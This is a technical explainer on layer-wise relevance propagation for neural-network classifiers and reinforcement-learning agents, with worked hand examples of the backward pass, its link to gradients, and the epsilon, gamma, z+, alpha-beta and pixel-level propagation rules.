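# Layer-wise relevance propagation and its use on classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents

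## The question the method answers, and the networks it is used on

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. Suppose a network gives a photograph the score 4 for the class "cat". LRP divides the 4 among the photograph's pixels, in positive or negative shares that add up to the score exactly or approximately. A pixel's share is called its relevance, and a picture of all the shares is called a relevance map. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers have since applied it to networks that play video games and control simulated bodies or robots, which are trained differently from classifiers but do much the same arithmetic.

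### From pixels to scores

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a collection of simple units, the neurons. The first layer holds the input; for an image, that means the brightness values of the pixels. A neuron in any later layer takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out (their activations), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own, the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. Bach and colleagues write this as

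z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j  and  x_j = g(z_j)

where x_i is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, w_ij the weight on its connection to neuron j, b_j the bias and g the fixed function. The product x_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and LRP works with these products throughout. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The kink at zero matters. Without it (or some other bend) a stack of layers would amount to one big weighted sum, and explaining that would take no special method.

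In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. In a convolutional layer, which image networks usually use near the input, each neuron receives input from only a small patch. Neurons at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter, so the filter detects the same pattern anywhere in the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation works on both kinds of layer because both compute weighted sums.

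The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class. Each neuron computes a sum, which is the score of its class and can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing it by the sum of these powers over all classes. For two classes with scores of 4 and 2, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

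LRP normally starts from the score before softmax. Bach and colleagues did this in their experiments on handwritten digits, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) define the target of an explanation the same way in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of related methods. One reason is saturation. Once a probability is close to 1, further evidence barely raises it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents a rival method, gives an example with a sigmoid output, the two-class relative of softmax. The score is the sum of two inputs, and the probability is 0.5 when the score is zero. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the probability is practically 1, and the first input gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still practically 1, so the two inputs split the same rise. The first input's credit falls to 0.25,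 although its contribution to the score has doubled.

Starting before softmax has a drawback, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 14 and 12 give the same 0.88 and 0.12 as scores of 4 and 2, but LRP then has 14 to divide among the pixels instead of 4. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to modify a network so that its scores depend heavily on units in one corner of a late layer, while its probabilities, and so its classifications, stay the same. The paper is mainly about methods that use gradients, but it raises the same concern about LRP. One remedy is the variant proposed in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), which starts from the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to every score, so that evidence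 for a competing class counts against the target.

### Explaining one decision

LRP is used to explain why a network produced its output for a particular input, such as why it classified a picture as a ship. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes this question from what the network has learned about ships in general. For the general question, the paper describes searching for a prototype, an input that makes the output for "ship" as high as possible. For a particular picture, it describes finding which of the picture's features contributed to the output.

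The evidence a network uses for a single decision can differ greatly from the average over many decisions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) show a network that relies mainly on the wheelhouse in one ship photograph, and on the sails or the bow in others. When relevance is averaged over many photographs, the most relevant region is the centre of the image, which is accurate but explains almost nothing about any single decision.

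A relevance map shows where in the input a score came from, but not what the hidden neurons represent. A person still has to look at the highlighted pixels and decide what they depict.

The "decision" being explained can be a class other than the one the network chose. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a summary from the group that developed the method, notes that one can compute a map for any possible prediction. Bach and colleagues explained the scores for both "4" and "9" on an image of a handwritten 4. The blank space at the top of the digit was strong evidence for "4" and counted against "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there.

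### How the score would change, and what it is made of

Before LRP, researchers usually scored pixels with sensitivity analysis, which uses the gradient of the output to measure how fast the score would rise or fall if a pixel changed slightly. LRP is a form of decomposition and aims to measure how much of the score each pixel supplied. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) gives a linear example that shows how different these two measures are.

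A classifier with two inputs, each with weight 2, computes f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂. Its score is 4 for both (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The gradient is also the same in both cases, 2 for each input, because it depends only on the weights. Decomposition splits the score into 6 from x₁ and −2 from x₂ in the first case, and −2 and 6 in the second. Unlike the gradient, it shows which input made the score positive in each case.

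*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) explains the general difference between sensitivity analysis and decomposition. For a linear classifier, sensitivity analysis gives each pixel its squared or absolute weight, whatever the pixel's value. Decomposition multiplies the weight by the value, so a feature counts only if it is present and the classifier responds to it. On a photograph of a scooter, the paper's sensitivity map marks stretches of empty street. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the scooter score. The LRP map marks parts of the scooter.

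Bach and colleagues also objected that gradients do not explain what moved an image's score away from zero, which they treat as the point of greatest uncertainty. Positive scores mean "present" and negative scores mean "absent". The gradient at the image is not directly related to the size of the score there. It may also point towards a nearby peak where the score is still positive, rather than towards the closest point where the classification would flip.

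Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, give evidence that the difference between gradients and LRP can matter a good deal in trained networks. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that weather scientists use as a standard example of chaos, and computed explanations with several methods. Gradients were almost uncorrelated with both LRP and gradient × input (each input's value times its gradient), with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. When signs were ignored, the correlations rose to at most 0.35. A network with three inputs is very different from an image classifier, but the result makes it hard to treat one kind of map as a rough version of the other. Higgs and colleagues do not conclude that gradients are useless. A forecaster needs the gradient to see where small errors in the starting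 state will grow, while LRP is more useful for auditing what the network relies on.

Decomposition has its own difficulties, and two of them appear even in tiny examples. The first is that requiring the shares to add up to the score does not determine what the shares are. Bach and colleagues give a formula that splits a linear score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For the input (3, −1) above, it gives shares of 3 and 1. These add up to 4, as 6 and −2 do, but they assign a positive share to the input that lowered the score. Choosing the sensible division requires a further principle.

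The other difficulty is that an input's share can differ from the change in output when that input is removed. In the linear case the two match, since setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by exactly 6. If the same sum passes through a ReLU, the output for (3, −1) is still 4, but setting x₁ to zero makes the sum −2, so the ReLU returns 0 and the output falls by only 4. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the attribution of a prediction to its features from the causal effect of intervening on them, and they regard confusion between the two as a major source of misreading.

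### Where the method came from

For a linear classifier the right shares are fairly obvious, and Bach and colleagues say that the linear case is nothing new. The shares are harder to determine when the classifier's inputs are the outputs of several layers of computation, because a single pixel then has no term of its own in the final sum.

Landecker and colleagues proposed a solution called contribution propagation two years before LRP. Their networks alternate between matching patterns and taking maxima, with a linear classifier on top. The method finds how much each top-level feature contributes to the classifier's output, divides that contribution among the nodes that fed the feature, and continues down to the pixels. At each node the fractions lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the node takes a maximum, its largest input receives the whole contribution. They tested the method on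 a network that distinguished chairs from dalmatians with 94% accuracy. From visual inspection, they judged that 5 of 60 test images had been classified correctly mainly because of the background. The count is subjective and the set is small, but this is an early example of the kind of check people later used LRP for.

LRP follows the same backward route, and Montavon and colleagues credit the earlier work with the propagation approach. Bach and colleagues added a general treatment. They defined LRP by constraints, chiefly that the total relevance stay the same from layer to layer, and allowed different formulas that meet them. Their basic formula for ordinary neurons divides relevance in proportion to contributions. It lets an input receive a negative share at any layer, which is impossible with fractions between 0 and 1.

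The method also applies to bag-of-words models, a type of image classifier that was still common in 2015. Such a model describes many small patches of an image numerically, compares them with a fixed vocabulary of typical patches ("visual words"), and summarises the comparisons in one list of numbers, which a conventional classifier then scores. The model has no neurons, but relevance can still pass back through its stages, from the score to the entries of the list, from there to the patches, and from each patch in equal parts to the pixels it covers.

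### Agents that learn by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. An image classifier is trained on images labelled with the right class, but the agent isn't given the right action. It has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that yields as much reward as possible over time. Many agents do this using Q-values. The Q-value of an action is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

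In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained convolutional networks to estimate Q-values for seven Atari games from the screen alone, and named them deep Q-networks (DQNs). Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted highest Q-value in the next state. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1, so the Q-values are closer to estimates of the number of future scoring events than of future points.

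An Atari frame is a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, then shrank and cropped it to 84 × 84. They stacked the last four frames to form the network's input, which contains 28,224 numbers. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, explains that the stack makes movement visible to the network. A single frame would not show which way a ball is moving.

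In the 2013 network, the input then passes through two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 256 neurons, all with ReLUs. The better-known 2015 version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 512 neurons. In both networks, the last layer has one output for each action and no softmax. The 2013 games allowed between 4 and 18 actions. If a game allows six actions, as in the example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network outputs six Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the largest, except for occasional random moves to explore.

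LRP works on a DQN in almost the same way as on an image classifier. Both networks take in an array of pixels and output a row of scores, and the backward pass starts from whichever score the user chooses. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to both photographs and Atari frames in the same study. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats an agent's network as a function from an image to outputs and computes a relevance score for each pixel. The map for a DQN covers all four input frames, so a ball can receive relevance at each of its last four positions.

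The chosen score has a different meaning here, though, which affects how to read the map. Suppose the Q-value is 10.2 for moving left and 10.0 for moving right. Most of the 10.2 reflects a promising state of the game and would be there whichever way the agent moved; the choice depended on the remaining 0.2. A map that divides up the 10.2 may therefore reveal more about why the network's estimate is high than about why the agent went left. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a related criticism of attribution methods in general, that they account for the chosen action without showing why the agent preferred it to the alternatives. The starting point could instead be the difference between the two highest Q-values, since most explanation methods require only one number, which may combine several outputs, as Higgs and colleagues point out.

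## The backward pass, step by step

LRP runs through the network twice. The forward pass computes the scores as usual and stores every neuron's activation. The backward pass starts at the output and uses the stored activations to divide the score, one layer at a time.

To begin, the user picks one output neuron. Its relevance is its own score, and every other output neuron gets a relevance of zero. Each neuron j then divides its relevance R_j among the neurons i that feed it. Bach and colleagues call the pieces messages:

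R_(i←j) = (q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) · R_j

Here q_ij measures how much neuron i mattered to neuron j. The sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs of j, so the fractions add up to 1. A propagation rule is a choice of q, and the simplest choice, the basic rule, sets q_ij to the contribution x_i w_ij. A neuron usually feeds several neurons in the layer above, so it receives several messages, and its relevance is their sum:

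R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j)

The program applies the same two formulas to each lower layer in turn until it reaches the inputs. In a convolutional layer, a pixel receives a message from every neuron whose patch covers it. With 64 filters and a patch of 3 × 3 pixels around every position, a pixel away from the edge receives 576 messages.

The activation function g appears in neither formula. As Bach and colleagues point out, it affects the result only through R_j, so the division also works for functions that have no gradient. A ReLU neuron with a negative sum needs no special treatment. It outputs zero and contributes nothing to the layer above, so under the basic rule it receives no relevance and passes none on.

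### Why the shares add up to the score

The proof of conservation takes two lines. Add up the relevance of a lower layer, and swap the order of the two sums:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j R_(i←j) = Σ_j Σ_i R_(i←j)

= Σ_j R_j · (Σ_i q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) = Σ_j R_j

Each layer therefore has the same total relevance as the layer above it. At the output layer this total is f(x), the chosen score, because the other outputs start at zero. The relevance of the inputs therefore also adds up to f(x). In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) compare this with Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

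The proof's only assumption about q is that no denominator is zero, so it also holds for the formula in the previous section that gave a positive share to an input that lowered the score. Bach and colleagues mention an optional condition that, when a neuron's relevance and its sum are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution should not receive a smaller share than one with a smaller contribution. Their formulas for neural networks meet it, but the condition does not determine the exact shares.

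### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = 2·h₁ + h₂

For the input x = (2, 1), the forward pass gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and y = 5. The backward pass starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. In the forward pass, h₁ contributed 2 to y and h₂ contributed 3, so the basic rule assigns them relevances of 2 and 3.

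Next, h₁ distributes its relevance of 2 to its inputs. They contributed 2 and −1 to a sum of 1, so x₁ gets 2/1 of that relevance, which is 4, and x₂ gets −1/1 of it, which is −2. The inputs of h₂ contributed 2 and 1 to a sum of 3, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1.

| Message | to x₁ | to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from h₁ | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| from h₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance of the input | 6 | −1 | 5 |

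The sign of an input's share shows whether the input counted for or against the chosen output. Here x₁ is evidence for y. The other input, x₂, lowers h₁ and raises h₂. Because h₁ has twice the weight in y, the net share of x₂ is −1, slight evidence against y. Bach and colleagues explain that the message changes sign when an input's contribution opposes the neuron's overall sum. If the neuron itself has negative relevance, the signs flip again, so an input that helps activate a neuron that counts against y also counts against y.

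Removing the inputs one at a time gives a partial check of these shares. Setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 5 to 6, as its share of −1 would suggest. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 5 to 1, a drop of 4 rather than the 6 its share would suggest, because h₁ cannot go below zero.

### The basic rule and the gradient

As long as both hidden sums are positive, the small network reduces to y = 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂. Its gradients are 3 and −1. Multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 6 and −1, the same shares that LRP produced.

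Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved that this holds for deep ReLU networks in general. Follow the relevance along one path, from an output neuron k through a hidden neuron j to an input i. The basic rule multiplies two fractions:

(x_i w_ij / z_j) · (x_j w_jk / z_k) · R_k

An active ReLU outputs its weighted input sum, so x_j equals z_j and the two cancel. The starting relevance R_k is the score z_k, so these cancel too. This leaves x_i w_ij w_jk, the input times the product of the weights along the path. Adding this up over all active paths gives the input times the gradient. An inactive neuron has zero gradient and zero relevance, so its paths contribute nothing in either method.

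Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) extended the comparison to other activation functions in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that the basic rule always gives the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio g(z)/z replaces the slope of g at every neuron. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same, 1 or 0. For the hyperbolic tangent, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, which is still sensible. The sigmoid causes trouble because it is 0.5 at z = 0, so the ratio becomes very large near zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did not produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, and they suspected that these large ratios were concentrating the relevance on a few inputs.

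The equivalence also gives a second proof of conservation, because in a ReLU network without biases, the inputs times their gradients add up to the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), a paper on a related method, states this result.

Agreement with the gradient has a drawback, because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump. For the input (2, 1.99), the small network's score is 4.01 and the shares are 6 and −1.99. Raising x₂ to 2.01 leaves the score at 4.01 but switches h₁ off, and the shares become 2 and 2.01. This small change turns x₂ from evidence against y into about half of the evidence for it. With the first input, h₁ contributed only 0.02 to the score, yet it sent 4 to x₁ and −3.98 to x₂.

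Deep networks have many such switches. The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues applies an image classifier to successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and finds that the gradient of the "barbell" score changes much faster than the score. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore advise reserving the basic rule for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image network. The next section covers other rules, which deliberately depart from the gradient.

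### Biases

A bias adds to a neuron's sum without coming from any input, so it is unclear who should get its share. Suppose h₂ has a bias of 1. For the input (2, 1) it then puts out 4, and the score is 6. If the bias counts as part of the denominator, h₂ sends 2 to x₁, 1 to x₂ and 1 to the bias. The inputs end up with 6 and −1 as before, which is 1 short of the score. Bach and colleagues give the general formula:

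Σ_i R_(i←j) = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

A bias can also make the total too large. With a bias of −1 the score is 4, but the inputs still get 6 and −1, which add up to 5.

One way to restore the total is to divide the bias's share equally among the inputs, which Bach and colleagues mention. With the bias of 1, this gives 6.5 and −0.5. The other way is to leave the bias out of the denominator, so that h₂ divides its whole 4 in the ratio 2 to 1, and the shares come to about 6.67 and −0.67. Both pairs add up to 6, but they credit the inputs with the bias's contribution. Leaving the shortfall visible seems more honest, and it preserves the equivalence with gradient × input, which Shrikumar and colleagues proved for denominators that include the bias.

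### Pooling and normalisation

Image networks often contain pooling layers, which shrink the image by summarising each small patch in one number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the usual formulas apply. If a patch holds the activations 1, 5, 2 and 0, they receive 1/8, 5/8, 2/8 and none of the relevance. Max-pooling passes on only the largest activation, which usually receives all of the relevance. Bach and colleagues justify this as the limit of an average that raises the activations to a power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the result approaches the maximum, and the 5's share of the relevance rises from 0.625 at p = 1 to about 0.97 at p = 4.

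Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's sum to keep activations in a convenient range. During training the scale depends on the other images in the batch, but afterwards the layer only subtracts a stored mean μ, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a constant γ and adds a constant β. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, the result is another weighted sum, with weights γw/σ and bias β + γ(b − μ)/σ. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend merging the layer into its neighbour before running LRP.

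The merged bias now contains the stored mean, which can affect conservation. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* reports that implicit biases of this kind are often much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks. Even a network with tiny explicit biases may therefore leave a good part of its score unassigned.

Some older image networks use local renormalisation, which divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the squared activations of its neighbours. The divisor changes with the image, so it cannot be merged into a fixed weighted sum. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares two treatments. The simpler one ignores the division and passes all relevance to the activation being normalised. The other approximates the layer by a first-order Taylor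 expansion, a linear approximation around a chosen point, and also gives the neighbours that reduced the activation a share of relevance with the opposite sign.

To compare the resulting maps, they replaced pixels with random noise, most relevant first, and measured the area under the curve of the network's falling score. A smaller area means that the map assigned high relevance to pixels the network depended on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Taylor version reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 when the other layers used the basic rule with a small constant added to the denominators. On two sets of larger photographs, ImageNet and MIT Places, the benefit depended on that constant. With a constant of 1, the area shrank by 35.84 and 33.13, but with a constant of 100 it grew by 8.47 and 5.34. The best treatment of one layer type evidently depends on the rule used in the others.

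### Which score to start from

The backward pass will divide whatever number the user places at the top, and the choice decides what question the map answers. Give the small network a second output for a rival class, y′ = 4·h₁. For the input (2, 1) the rival scores 4, so the network still prefers y with its 5. Three maps are of interest:

| Starting point | Value | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of y | 5 | 6 | −1 |
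| Score of y′ | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Difference y − y′ | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Starting the backward pass from the raw score for y identifies x₁ as the evidence for y. Starting from the difference between the scores for y and y′ instead identifies x₂ as the evidence for y over y′, because x₁ supports y′ even more than it supports y.

The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues shows the same reversal on a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. When they explained the raw score for "passenger car", both vehicles received positive relevance. When they instead explained the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the class probability after softmax, the locomotive received negative relevance, as evidence for a competing class. With two classes, the log-odds equal the difference between the scores. With more classes, they are a smoothed minimum of the differences between the target's score and each competing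 class's score, so the highest-scoring competing class matters most.

Starting from the softmax probability instead of the score only rescales the result. In the example, the probability of y is about 0.73. Placing 0.73 at the output neuron instead of 5 multiplies every share by the same factor and leaves the picture unchanged, because the rival's relevance is still zero. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* criticises the standard start because it considers only the target class, which can assign relevance to the wrong regions. The paper proposes a softmax-gradient start that counts rivals against the target, but its starting values add up to zero, so the shares no longer add up to a score.

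Shrikumar and colleagues suggest another comparison, between the target class and the average class. They take the weights from each neuron to the class scores and subtract their mean from each one. The softmax probabilities stay the same, but a neuron that contributes equally to every class now gets no credit. Subtracting the mean bias from each bias also removes any number added equally to all scores, which was the ambiguity described in the previous section.

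The right choice depends on the question. A raw score is suited to explaining what the network detected in the picture, and a difference is suited to explaining why it output one label rather than another.

### What a map costs, and how software computes it

LRP needs one forward and one backward pass to produce a map, however many pixels the image has. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues compared its running time with that of occlusion and integrated gradients on two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the network again for each patch. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

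| Maps per second | on VGG-16 | on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |

LRP took only about three times as long as a forward pass, which makes it practical to compute maps for a whole dataset. How much faster it is than integrated gradients depends partly on the settings, since the review used 25 network evaluations per map for integrated gradients. LRP needs access to the weights and activations, whereas occlusion works even on a model that one can only query over the internet. Someone also has to choose an LRP rule for each layer.

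Programs rarely compute the messages one by one. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, written for a set of explanation tools in the Julia programming language, breaks the work for each layer into four steps. In the small network, the step from the hidden layer to the inputs goes as follows:

1. Compute the sums of the hidden neurons: z = (1, 3).
2. Divide their relevance by these sums: s = (2/1, 3/3) = (2, 1).
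3. Send s back through the weights: c = (1·2 + 1·1, −1·2 + 1·1) = (3, −1).
4. Multiply by the inputs: R = (2·3, 1·(−1)) = (6, −1).

The numbers in step 3 are the gradients from before. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, performs the same step at a linear layer. Other rules mostly change the weights used in steps 1 and 3.

Every deep-learning library already computes gradients, and LRP can use the same code. Ancona and colleagues published a five-line function for TensorFlow that replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. Multiplying the result of the library's ordinary gradient command by the input then gives the LRP shares. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, has an LRP implementation based partly on their paper, according to its *LRP* documentation, and lets each layer have its own rule. LXT's *Quickstart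 for the Mathematical Explicit Version* describes a more literal approach, with functions that behave normally in the forward pass but return relevance in the backward pass. This approach is slower, and the documentation recommends it mainly for debugging and for learning how the method works.

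## The propagation rules and where each is used

The basic rule agrees with the gradient, so its maps jump where the gradient does. Most of the other rules follow the gradient less closely to produce steadier maps, and a few address a problem that arises only at the input pixels. They all use the same backward pass as the basic rule and change only the fractions by which a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs.

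The small network from the previous section can illustrate the effect of each change to the basic rule. For the input (2, 1), h₁ and h₂ had sums of 1 and 3 and relevances of 2 and 3. The basic rule then gave x₁ a share of 6 and x₂ a share of −1. The examples below change only the rule in the lower layer.

### Damping weak neurons: the ε-rule

Bach and colleagues proposed adding a constant ε to the denominator:

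R_(i←j) = x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The sign function gives ε the same sign as the denominator, so adding it always moves the denominator away from zero. With ε = 1, h₁ divides by 2 instead of 1 and passes on half of its relevance, sending 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The larger neuron h₂ divides by 4 instead of 3 and passes on three quarters, sending 1.5 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂. The inputs end up with 3.5 and −0.25, and the remaining 1.75 is not assigned to any input.

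This loss is deliberate, and it is largest for neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. Under the basic rule, raising x₂ from 1.99 to 2.01 made the shares jump from (6, −1.99) to (2, 2.01). With ε = 1, the same increase changes them only from (1.64, 1.55) to (1.60, 1.61). Samek and colleagues describe how, in a large network, the constant pushes the relevance of neurons with weak net contributions towards zero, which makes the map sparser.

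With the ε-rule, however, the shares no longer add up to the score. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists it among the few rules whose fractions add up to different totals for different neurons, so rescaling the map to restore the score would distort it.

The effect of ε also depends on the size of the sums it is added to. A value of 1 changes the result a lot when the sums are 1 and 3, but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016) sets ε to 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's sums, which is 0.56 for sums of 1 and 3. With a very small ε, the rule only prevents division by zero. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) leaves this version out of its results table because the results were identical to those of the basic rule.

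### Favouring positive contributions: γ and z⁺

The γ-rule increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing:

R_(i←j) = x_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_i′ x_i′ (w_i′j + γ w_i′j⁺) · R_j

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the contributions to h₁ change from 2 and −1 to 4 and −1, so h₁ sends 2.67 to x₁ and −0.67 to x₂. Both contributions to h₂ double, so it still sends 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The total relevance is 4.67 for x₁ and 0.33 for x₂.

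As γ grows, negative contributions matter less and less, and in the limit they drop out. This leaves the z⁺-rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only:

R_(i←j) = (x_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_i′ (x_i′ w_i′j)⁺ · R_j

Now h₁ passes all of its relevance, 2, to x₁, and h₂ splits its 3 as before, with 2 going to x₁ and 1 to x₂, so x₁ receives 4 in total and x₂ receives 1.

The sign of x₂'s relevance therefore depends on γ, even though the network and input stay the same. Its share is −1 at γ = 0, −0.33 at γ = 0.25, 0 at γ = 0.5 and 0.33 at γ = 1, and it approaches 1 as γ increases further.

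Suppressing negative contributions has two benefits. Samek and colleagues argue that in a stack of many convolutional layers, the positive or negative effect of each pixel can be hard to identify, so it is more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels that act together. Favoring positive contributions has that effect. It also avoids a problem with the basic rule, which can send out large shares of opposite sign that nearly cancel, as h₁ did near its switching point. Under the z⁺-rule, a neuron with positive relevance can only divide that relevance into non-negative shares.

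Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) show in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that when the starting relevance is 1, the z⁺-rule keeps the sum of the relevance shares between 0 and 1 at every layer, however large the network's weights are. The corresponding limit for gradients grows with the product of the weights' sizes across layers. Independence from weight size may also be a drawback, because a map that hardly responds to the weights may not reveal much about them. Binder and colleagues propose that this independence explains why such maps change little in randomisation tests, which a later section covers.

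A more obvious weakness of the z⁺-rule is that it ignores negative contributions. In the small network, x₂ lowers h₁ from 2 to 1 but receives no relevance from h₁. The γ-rule keeps some of this negative evidence, but someone has to choose the value of γ.

Both rules are meant for layers whose inputs are zero or positive, such as the outputs of ReLUs. The γ-rule is meant to strengthen positive contributions, but if an input is negative, increasing a positive weight strengthens a negative contribution. Binder and colleagues write the rule so that it amplifies positive contributions instead of positive weights. The two versions differ only when some inputs are negative.

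### Separate budgets: the αβ-rule

Bach and colleagues had already proposed a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately and keeps both:

R_(i←j) = ( α · (x_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_i′ (x_i′ w_i′j)⁺ − β · (x_i w_ij)⁻ / Σ_i′ (x_i′ w_i′j)⁻ ) · R_j

The superscript minus keeps negative contributions and sets positive ones to zero. The rule distributes α times the neuron's relevance among the inputs that raised its sum, and −β times its relevance among the inputs that lowered it. Choosing α − β = 1 should make these shares add up to the neuron's relevance. The z⁺-rule is the case α = 1, β = 0, and another common choice is α = 2, β = 1.

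With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁, which has a relevance of 2, sends 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. Neuron h₂, which has a relevance of 3, sends 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. It should also send −3 to the inputs that lowered its sum, but there are none. In total, x₁ receives 8 and x₂ receives 0, which add up to 8 instead of the 5 that h₁ and h₂ had between them.

Papers often state the conservation property without mentioning this exception. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), for example, lists the αβ-rule among those that guarantee conservation when the parameters meet the constraint. Binder and colleagues derive a total of 1 for the fractions, but their sum includes a term for the negative contributions, which assumes that there are some. A neuron with hundreds of inputs will usually have both positive and negative contributions. In small networks, or where most inputs are zero, a neuron may have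 only one kind, so the total is worth checking.

The sign of β can also cause mistakes, because the convention differs between papers. Samek and colleagues put a minus sign before β and require α − β = 1, as above. Kohlbrenner and colleagues put a plus sign there and require α + β = 1, so their version of α = 2, β = 1 is α = 2, β = −1. Binder and colleagues replace α with 1 + β. If someone copies α = 2, β = −1 from a paper into a program that expects α = 2, β = 1, the program adds the share of the negative contributions instead of subtracting it, and every neuron with both positive and negative contributions passes on three times its relevance.

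### Rules for the pixels

Many programs store a black pixel as zero. All the rules so far multiply by the input, so they give a black pixel no relevance, although its blackness may be important to the decision. For the input (2, 0), h₁ and h₂ are both 2 and the score is 6, all of which goes to x₁. But if x₂ were 2, the score would be 4, so the score depends on x₂ being dark. Other programs shift the scale so that some pixels are negative, which breaks the assumption behind the γ- and z⁺-rules.

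One remedy is to ignore the pixel values in the first layer. The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its n inputs, and the w²-rule divides it in proportion to the squared weights:

flat: R_(i←j) = R_j / n

w²: R_(i←j) = w_ij² / Σ_i′ w_i′j² · R_j

In the small network every lower-layer weight is 1 or −1, so the w²-rule and the flat rule agree. They give x₁ and x₂ a relevance of 3 each for the input (2, 0), and 2.5 each for the usual input (2, 1). If the weight from x₂ to h₁ were −3, the w²-rule would give x₂ nine tenths of h₁'s relevance, while the flat rule would still give it half.

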